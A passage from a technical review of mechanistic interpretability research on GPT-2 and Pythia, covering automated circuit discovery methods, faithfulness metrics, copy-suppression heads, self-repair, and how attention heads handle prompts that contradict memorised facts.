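3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. If the distance grows by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat this for the node's other incoming edges, then move to earlier nodes until none are left.

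The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If *H*′ is the graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

KL(*G*, *H*′) − KL(*G*, *H*) < τ

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, an ACDC run with τ = 0.0575 took eight minutes and returned a circuit with nine heads. All nine are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, and they are enough to do the task, but none is a negative name mover. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, ACDC found the negative heads, along with many that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed. With the lead of the right name as the metric instead of the KL divergence, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold.

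The parallel model from the first section shows why. Removing its fact head increases the lead of "Google" from 1 to 3. If the algorithm is set to preserve a high lead, this counts as an improvement, so it always removes the head. If "Google" and "Apple" are the only candidates, the same removal changes the probability of "Google" from 73% to 95%, a KL divergence of 0.27. An algorithm that uses KL divergence will keep the head only if τ is no higher than 0.27. The choice of metric and threshold alone can therefore determine whether a discovered circuit includes heads that work against the answer.

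Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC on how well it separated edges in the hand-found circuit from all others, across many thresholds. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the lead. But the reference circuit is rough. Wang and colleagues had described connections between groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the next, which produced 1,041 edges. Some of these probably don't matter, and an algorithm that correctly left them out would score lower.

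### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

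(*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

where *z* is the output of *u* on the clean prompt, *z*′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and *g* is the gradient of the lead with respect to the input of *v*. In other words, EAP measures how steeply the lead changes at the clean prompt and assumes that it keeps changing at that rate. The algorithm then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, whether positive or negative.

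On the Mary and John sentences, most edges from the name movers had negative estimates, because corrupting them reduces the lead. Most edges from the negative name movers had positive estimates. Ranking edges by absolute size can therefore include both kinds in the circuit. Estimates for edges from the earlier groups were centred on zero.

On average across three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. This was surprising because EAP's estimates are not very accurate. On a task of completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to narrow down the edges, then running ACDC on those that remain.

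A gradient can be especially misleading when an effect levels off. Suppose the lead rises from 0 to 1 as an activation *z* rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger *z*. Suppose also that *z* falls steadily from 3 to 0 as the input changes from clean to corrupted. Patching the edge then reduces the lead by 1, but EAP estimates no effect because the curve is flat at *z* = 3.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, and usually take five steps. In the example, these fall at *z* = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first step and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is much closer to the true value of −1, and more steps would bring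 it closer.

EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on four of six tasks, but not on the indirect object task. With the lead as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on the true effects of patching quickly passed 0.8.

Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with one found by hand and still be unfaithful, because a few missing edges can matter more than all the others. They saw the same problem when they compared tasks. The circuit for naming a thing's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. A moderate overlap is therefore poor evidence about whether two behaviours share a mechanism.

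### The MIB benchmark and later methods

By 2025 there were many discovery methods, and researchers had usually tested each in its own way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common benchmark with four tasks, including the indirect object task. They point out that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding every part with a strong effect on it, helpful or not. They propose a separate measure for each. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a proportion *k* of the model's edges, then

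CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

with both integrals running from *k* = 0 to *k* = 1. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well at many sizes. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that they closely match the model.

In the parallel model, a method scores better on CPR if it leaves the fact head out, because the copying head scores higher alone, but better on CMD if it includes the fact head. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid. That seems right, because CPR better fits the narrow reading of a circuit and CMD better fits the inclusive one, so no single benchmark score can settle whether an opposing component belongs in the circuit.

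EAP-IG, in the version that averages over inputs, was the best method overall on both measures. These are the CMD scores on the indirect object task, where 0 is best:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| True patching effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
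| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

True patching effects may have done poorly in Qwen because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. But measuring edges one at a time also misses edges that matter only together, as the two negative name movers seem to.

Good scores on this measure don't guarantee that a method finds the right edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect object task using a circuit they had specified in advance, then scored each method on how well it separated the circuit's edges from the rest. The best score was 0.81, from a version of EAP-IG that averages over activations. The version that did best overall scored 0.71, and random edges scored 0.44.

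Later work has improved the search without replacing these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several methods and excluding components with unstable effects were particularly effective. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single system to remove edges from GPT-2 small. After training on twelve behaviours, four of them versions of the indirect object task, the system found faithful circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on. However, a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits and uses less computation, and the system starts from 3,000 candidate edges chosen by EAP-IG.

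Researchers have also begun to use language models as interpretability agents. The indirect object circuit has become a doubtful test of these agents because it is so well known, and an agent that names the right heads may have memorized them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, lists its groups of heads and refers to the published work. The answer wrongly describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the logit of the repeated name, when they actually redirect the name movers' attention.

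### How much do the scores depend on the method?

The 87% figure depends on one way of removing the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different scores. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections (edges) instead, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the test may have removed parts outside the circuit that work against the right name. Replacing ablated outputs with those from a single other sentence, rather than with averages, lowered the scores, as did ablating heads at every position in the sentence. Some combinations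 of these choices gave scores below zero.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's average lead gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 288%, because the second sentence scores 500%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. When Miller and colleagues used the second, the scores were substantially higher, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

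Miller and colleagues partly answer their own criticism by pointing out that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Two ablations can therefore test different things without either being wrong. Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must compute that itself to pass the test. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to select between the names.

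Miller and colleagues support this with tiny transformers whose algorithms are known exactly. Conmy and colleagues had reported that ACDC and two other methods failed to recover the correct circuits in these models. But the supposedly correct circuits assumed that ablation replaced activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. This defends the discovery methods convincingly, but it also means that a faithfulness score means little unless researchers state how they obtained it.

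Testing whole heads instead of individual edges can make a circuit look much more accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for a copying task in Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, rather than only the edges the algorithm had chosen, made the circuits' accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher.

Miller and colleagues make a second criticism, which a more precise definition of the task doesn't answer. With the method held fixed, the indirect object circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences. It did better when the sentence began with the name that is later repeated ("John and Mary … John") than when it began with the other name ("Mary and John … John"). An average can hide such failures because sentences where the circuit overshoots offset those where it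 falls short.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. A circuit that fails such tests can still be a useful approximation. The circuit found by Wang and colleagues can be defended on these grounds as a description of the main heads involved, but not as an account of everything the model uses, and they themselves reported that it failed the hardest completeness test.

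Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, that the indirect object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. In these cases the circuit no longer matches the model's behavior well, whereas when Wang and colleagues repeated both names, the model itself became less accurate, as their account had suggested it would. Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain sentences from their 15 templates, but Miller and colleagues got uneven results on such sentences too. One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses somewhat different circuits for different templates, so a single circuit fitted to all of them matches none exactly.

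## An attention head that suppresses copying

Wang and colleagues saw the two negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", but they only studied sentences from 15 templates. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 learned from. They found that the head behaves in much the same way throughout this text, lowering the logit of a token that appears in the prompt and that the model is already likely to predict. They call this behavior copy suppression.

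### From prediction to suppression

Copy suppression has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of a token that already occurs in the prompt.
2. The head attends to that occurrence.
3. The head's output lowers the token's logit.

One of their examples is "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love", which would repeat a word from the prompt. At "and", L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, so the correct word, "war", becomes more likely. Suppose "love" and "war" are the only candidates, with logits of 4 and 3. The model then gives "war" a probability of 27%. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit for "love", the probability of "war" rises to 73%, although the head hasn't raised the logit for "war" and doesn't need to encode the proverb.

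L10H7 attends by comparing the token that the model is about to predict with the tokens in the prompt. It can do this because earlier components have added the predicted token's direction to the residual stream. An induction head instead compares the current token with records of earlier ones.

### How much of the head's effect this explains

The weights support both parts of this account. McDougall and colleagues used the OV circuit to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". When the head attended strongly to a token in real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

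To test the QK circuit, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. In 95.7% of cases, the head's highest attention score went to the same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had just read. This suggests that the head wasn't just matching copies of the current token, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

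To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position they kept only its output from the 5% of prompt tokens that the model was most inclined to predict next, and from each of these only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − *D*(restricted head) / *D*(ablated head)

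where *D* is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, and the ablated head contributes only its average output to the logits. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

This figure depends on several choices. The share was 82% when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, whether up or down. L10H7 scored highest, but many other late heads also scored above 50% when the researchers restricted them in similar ways, so a fairly high score doesn't by itself identify a suppressor.

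The restricted head also kept its original attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated these using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted an adjustment for each token. They have therefore explained what the head does to a token better than why it attends to that token.

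### Why lowering a likely token can help

Suppose a copied token leads its only rival by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 98%, and the head halves this lead, reducing the probability to 88%. The loss then rises by 0.11 if the copied token is right and falls by 1.89 if it is wrong. Suppression therefore lowers the average loss as long as the copied token is right less than about 95% of the time.

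Removing L10H7's direct contribution to the logits in GPT-2 small changed the model from overconfident to underconfident on average. The head improves predictions on average, but it makes them worse almost as often as it makes them better.

This doesn't show why copy-suppressing heads form. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may correct overconfidence, crude copying by earlier heads, or a tendency to repeat the current token, which results from using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The last can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

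If suppression corrects crude copying, it should develop after copying does. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports this order in Pythia models learning the indirect object task. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name over the repeated one, "John", only 32% of the time, partly because of copying heads. A head that lowers "John" became active later, and inserting its fully trained weights into early versions of three models produced 35–68% of their eventual improvement. Unlike this head, L10H7 lowers the correct name, so the two may work differently.

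### Self-repair

If a copying head stops promoting "Mary", a suppressing head has less to suppress. The model therefore loses less than the copying head was contributing. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components offset the ablation of an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define its size as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

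Suppose a copying head adds 2 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 1.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Ablating the copying head removes both effects. The head's direct effect falls by 2 but the logit falls by only 0.6, so the self-repair is 1.4. This self-repair occurs because the later component stops subtracting 1.4, not because another component replaces the copying head.

The backup name movers replace copying that is lost when the name movers are ablated. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. According to McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair by later attention heads on this task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backup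 heads' part in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. After they ablated the three name movers, the backup heads' contribution to the lead of "Mary" rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both kinds of response in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They ablated whole layers, one at a time, on 1,209 prompts that required the model to recall a fact. When they ablated an attention layer, another attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered the token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly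 disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda tested heads one at a time on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models. In models of several families and sizes, later components partly compensated for the loss of many late heads. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

Some of this repair needs no later head or MLP block. A transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes every other contribution larger. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that models learn to repair themselves, but this part looks like a side effect of the ablation.

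*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated these sources in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. When the researchers ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect object task, changes later in the network restored 0.97 logits of that name's lead. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest.

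Gupta and colleagues also found that suppression matters less in larger models. In Pythia, the suppressing heads removed an amount equal to about 25% of the final lead at 410 million parameters, but only 5% at 12 billion. When ablations removed 0.5 logits of direct effect from each model, the smaller model's lead ended slightly above normal, while the larger model's fell by 0.38. Results about self-repair in GPT-2 small may therefore overstate its importance in larger models.

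### Why single ablations mislead

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, ablating the three name movers lowers the lead by only 0.28. This measures how well the model performs without them, while their direct effect is a better measure of what they do in a normal run.

Backup heads are even easier to miss. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate with and without the name movers present, and look for candidates whose effect is larger without them. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

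Suppressing heads can also mask each other's effects. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, the other negative head, L11H10, has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more, which may be why Wang and colleagues saw a much larger rise in the lead when they removed both.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit discovery can usually work despite these problems, because a few components matter far more than the others and partial repair seldom hides them completely. The risk of missing a component is greater when its importance is borderline, or when the task is narrow and repair is nearly complete. The indirect object task is one of these narrow tasks, so researchers who study it have good reason to ablate components together as well as separately.

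### Does the head depend on the copying heads?

McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input that the negative heads received from the name movers with the name movers' output from sentences with three different names. L10H7 normally attends much more to "Mary" than to "John", but afterwards the difference in attention was only 0.08, and for L11H10 it was almost zero. This shows that the negative heads attend more to "Mary" because the name movers have promoted it.

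In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) moved the output of two name movers in steps from its normal value towards its value in the same sentence with the names exchanged. L10H7's opposition weakened almost in proportion. At the halfway point, its contribution to the lead had risen by about 0.89, seven times the change in any other head they tested. L11H10 responded largely to L10H7, and its response was similarly linear only when they also controlled L10H7.

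Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already active, whereas Rushing and Nanda had doubted that it has a single explanation. The gradual response is convincing evidence of this for L10H7, but weaker evidence for the backup heads, whose responses were much smaller and in two cases indistinguishable from zero.

This dependence matches the chained model from the first section, and it runs in one direction. The two name movers in that experiment are in layer 9, so L10H7 can't affect their output, and copying continues when L10H7 is removed.

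### One circuit with a brake, or a shared component?

The dependence test favours treating the name movers and L10H7 as one circuit, in which L10H7 partly counteracts the name movers. L10H7 reads their output, and a description without it would overstate how strongly the model predicts "Mary".

But this mechanism isn't specific to names. L10H7 can suppress most of GPT-2's vocabulary, and it responds to predictions from any component. McDougall and colleagues also tested for anti-induction, in which a head attends like an induction head but lowers the attended token's logit. L10H7 scored highest of all the heads in GPT-2 small both for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for suppressing the correct name in the indirect object task. Copy suppression can explain both results. Induction heads predict the next repeated token, name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 lowers whichever prediction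 it receives. If each task that involves copying had its own circuit, L10H7 would belong to all of those circuits, and its connection to the logits would add to their edge overlap even if they copied in different ways.

Similar opposition may be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Counting every reversal as a separate circuit would produce a new circuit at almost every layer.

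The two descriptions are compatible because a component can belong to several circuits. On the inclusive reading, L10H7 is part of the indirect object circuit whenever the model processes one of these sentences. The narrow reading treats copying and suppression as separate computations, with suppression taking the output of copying as its input. L10H7 does not produce a competing answer on either reading.

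This distinction also matters when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact, where L10H7 also contributes. If copying heads promote "Google" in the iPhone prompt, a head that suppresses copying will lower the logit for "Google" and so favour "Apple". Logit attribution would class it as a fact-favouring head even if it carries no information about who makes the iPhone.

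## When the prompt contradicts a known fact: GPT-2 and Pythia

On the iPhone prompt, a head that suppresses copying and a head that retrieves "Apple" from memory would both increase the lead of "Apple" over "Google". Two studies used this lead to search GPT-2 and Pythia for the heads involved, but reached different conclusions about what the fact-favouring heads do.

### Scaling one head in Pythia

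In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to produce 62,992 prompts. They classed an answer as coming from the prompt if the generated sentence contained the false capital (here "London"), and as memorised if it contained the true one ("Warsaw").

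The result depended on how often the names occurred in Pythia's training text. Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that were mentioned often, and they used the prompt's capital less often when that city was mentioned often. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory, first for the countries mentioned most and then for rarer ones. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated these experiments on 31 models and confirmed most of the trends, although a country's frequency had a clear effect in only 17 of the models.

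To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues measured how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b raised one city's logit relative to the other's. They used 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from the prompt and half from memory. From the strongest candidates, they chose a "memory head", 15.7 (head 7 of layer 15), and an "in-context head", 19.14. They then scaled a head's output by multiplying its value vectors by a constant.

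Giving head 15.7 a negative multiplier raised the share of prompt answers from 26% to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening head 19.14 also raised the share of prompt answers, but only by about 12 percentage points. Shifting the model towards memorised answers was harder. Strengthening head 15.7 raised their share only to 50%, and giving head 19.14 a negative multiplier had a similarly modest effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes to attention may not be enough because the MLP blocks hold the facts.

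The 86% overstates how much the model normally depends on head 15.7, because a negative multiplier does more than ablate a head. On the researchers' tuning prompts, the best multiplier was −0.7. If a head adds 2 to the lead of "Warsaw", ablating it removes 2. Multiplying its output by −0.7 turns the 2 into −1.4, a change of 3.4, so the head now favours "London".

The intervention also changed the form of the answers. Before it, 7,961 answers began by repeating the prompt's opening, "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of these gave the prompt's city. Many earlier answers had named neither the prompt's city nor the true capital, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Once a model starts to repeat a sentence from the prompt, induction heads can complete it, so some of the new answers may come from extra copying rather than a loss of memory.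 Yu and colleagues also suspect that the intervention encouraged copying.

It is also unclear whether head 15.7 raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". Yu and colleagues decomposed its OV circuit into the directions it can write to the residual stream. Many corresponded to place names, such as "Italy", "Naples" and "Guatemala", and the researchers concluded that the head promotes geographical information. But a head with exactly the opposite output would have the same directions, so a head that suppresses the copying of place names could produce the same list.

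Head 15.7 isn't a general memory head. Yu and colleagues applied the same multipliers to CounterFact, a collection of facts on many topics that Meng and colleagues had paired with false alternatives. The model then gave both the prompt's answer and the memorised one less often, and gave more invalid answers. Head 11.11 had a similar effect to 15.7 on capitals, although its weights showed no clear connection with geography.

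Changing the wording of a prompt can shift the answers as much as changing a head. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of prompt answers from Pythia-2.8b rose from 29% to 93%. Stating the false capital twice produced 85–97% prompt answers in every Pythia model. They didn't repeat the experiments on heads, but their results suggest that a large shift in the answers is weak evidence that a head stores or retrieves facts, since adding text about plant cells can also cause one.

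Restoring memorised answers also seems to be difficult in models other than Pythia. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied three newer models with one or two billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's activations when a statement in the prompt was irrelevant to the question and when it was relevant, then added multiples of this difference to the residual stream. A multiple of 3 made the models copy, and in the model they examined most closely it worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token. Restoring the memorised answer took a multiple of 30 and damaged fluency. It succeeded only at the false answer, where it interfered with copying by reducing the attention that later layers paid to that word.

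### Two heads that oppose the prompt in GPT-2

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts like the one about the iPhone, with facts and false alternatives from CounterFact. GPT-2 small gave the prompt's answer a higher probability than the memorised one in 96% of cases.

Ortu and colleagues intended to include only facts that GPT-2 completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. But Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that the true answer was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts. For the others, the model's memory of the fact may have been too weak to compete with the prompt. When they applied the intended filter, the memorised answer still won only 5% of the time.

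At the last position, the logits of both answers grew from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. The prompt's answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than MLP blocks did. Ortu and colleagues then measured each head's contribution to the gap. The heads with the largest effects also belong to the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues had found:

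| Heads in GPT-2 small | Answer they favour | Word they mainly attend to | Group in the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "Google" | "Google" | Name movers |
| L10H10 | "Google" | "Google" | Backup name movers |
| L10H7, L11H10 | "Apple" | "Google" | Negative name movers |

L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of the total contribution from heads that favoured the memorised answer. Both attended to "Google", as the prompt-favouring heads did, rather than to "iPhone", the subject from which recall would normally extract the fact. They favour "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google". On average, they lowered the logit of the prompt's answer by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the network, and they added less to the logit of the true answer than the average head in their layers.

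When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of memorised answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. This drop covers most of the memorised answers, but only about 350 of the 10,000 prompts. At their normal strength, the two heads change the answer only when the model already scores the memorised answer and the prompt's answer about equally.

Strengthening these heads had a much larger effect. In two GPT-2 heads, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the prompt's answer by 5. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, but the share of memorised answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

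These results show how strongly the heads can influence the answer, but they don't measure what the heads normally do. Attention weights from one position normally add up to 1, so a head could never itself produce the weight of 2.5 that comes from multiplying 0.5 by 5. In the terms Craver and colleagues use for biological mechanisms, this stimulation takes the part outside its normal range. The ablation is better evidence about the intact model, and its effect was much smaller.

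Yu and colleagues had found it hard to increase memorised answers by strengthening a head, possibly because of their method. They scaled everything the head moves from every position, while Ortu and colleagues scaled only what each head moves from the false answer's position. Strengthening a suppressing head at that position targets the copied word directly. Ortu and colleagues also point to their wider range of topics and the different form of their prompts.

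### Lowering one answer or raising the other

Suppose the only candidates are "Google", "Apple" and "the", and a researcher can either lower the logit of the company named in the prompt by 6 or raise the logit of "Apple" by 6. All the logits in this example are invented and are listed in the order "Google", "Apple", "the".

| Case | Logits at first | After lowering the prompt's answer | After raising "Apple" |
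|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, strong memory | 15, 13, 11: "Google" | 9, 13, 11: "Apple" | 15, 19, 11: "Apple" |
| False statement, weak memory | 15, 10, 11: "Google" | 9, 10, 11: "the" | 15, 16, 11: "Apple" |
| True statement | 6, 16, 11: "Apple" | 6, 10, 11: "the" | 6, 22, 11: "Apple" |

With a strong memory, both changes make "Apple" win with a lead of 4 over "Google". A researcher who recorded only the winner and this lead couldn't tell which change had happened. The probabilities differ somewhat: "Apple" gets 87% if "Google" falls and 98% if "Apple" rises, because raising "Apple" also increases its lead over "the".

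The two explanations differ in the other cases. Suppression can produce the true answer only if some other part of the model has already given that answer a high logit. When memory is weak, suppressing "Google" can let an unrelated word become the top prediction. When the prompt states the truth, a head that suppresses copying lowers the correct answer's logit. A head that retrieved "Apple" from memory would help in all three cases.

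### Are they "factual recall heads"?

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the case where the statement in the prompt is true. They examined whether "factual recall heads", a name they attribute to Ortu and colleagues, suppress answers that the model treats as false or suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

The researchers replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and again multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer. The share of correct answers fell steadily as the multiplier grew, though it should have changed little if the heads suppressed only false answers. In GPT-2 it was below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. In Pythia-6.9B it was also below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and the wrong answers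 were mostly "the" or "also".

Such large multipliers might damage any model's predictions, so Campregher and colleagues also scaled random heads in the same layers of GPT-2, using the prompts with false statements. With multipliers of up to 10, the model still mostly gave the prompt's answer. The choice of heads evidently matters, although the control would have been more informative if they had also run it on the true statements.

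They also found that much of the apparent recall could be copying. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer for about 50% of all prompts, but the rate was 71% when the subject contained the answer and only 23% when it didn't. In the second group, 45% of its answers were neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt.

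In most of these prompts, the competition may therefore have been between two words the model could copy. The intervention multiplies attention only to the false answer's position, so it strengthens suppression only there. The "Microsoft" in the subject gets no extra suppression and can become the model's answer without any recall from memory. Pythia-6.9B showed the same pattern, but with a smaller gap between the groups. When the subject didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%, so this larger model probably recalls more of the facts.

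Results from Dotsinski and colleagues also fit suppression. They followed the false statement with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", so that the model could no longer complete the prompt by repeating a sentence. GPT-2 now favoured the true answer in about half of the prompts, even with its heads unchanged. Multiplying the two attention weights by 5 then had these effects:

| Answer to the question | Heads unchanged | Heads strengthened |
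|---|---|---|
| Prompt's answer | 2,171 | 175 |
| True answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| Some other word | 0 | 1,403 |

After the intervention, the prompt's answer appeared in 1,996 fewer cases, but the true answer appeared in only 593 more. Other words made up the difference. The first column contains no other words because the researchers had excluded prompts that produced them. If the heads had been adding the fact, the true answer should have replaced the prompt's answer in far more of these cases. Dotsinski and colleagues report a 94% success rate after the intervention, but that figure leaves out the cases with other words. True answers rose from 50% to 64% of all 4,329 prompts.

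Weakening copying by other means had a similar effect to strengthening the suppressing heads. Campregher and colleagues changed only the first sentence, to the pattern "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google". This raised the number of true answers from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000 with the heads unchanged, and to 7,651 with a multiplier of 5. When both sentences followed the new pattern, GPT-2 gave only 45 true answers with the heads unchanged. The model copies more, and gives the true answer less often, when the two sentences match more closely.

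"Factual recall heads" is therefore a misleading name for L10H7 and L11H10, because they neither retrieve facts nor distinguish them from falsehoods. They attend to the answer in the prompt and suppress it even when it is true, so the correct answer has to come from elsewhere in the model. They increase the number of factual answers in these experiments because the researchers made nearly all the statements false. If most of the statements were true, the same heads would look like sources of error.

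Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also confirmed that the competition in GPT-2 happens mainly in the later layers and depends on a few specialised heads. But they describe the fact-favouring heads as "copy regulators" that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. The penalty fits the other results, but the reward is hard to reconcile with Campregher and colleagues' finding that strengthening the heads on true statements reduced correct answers.

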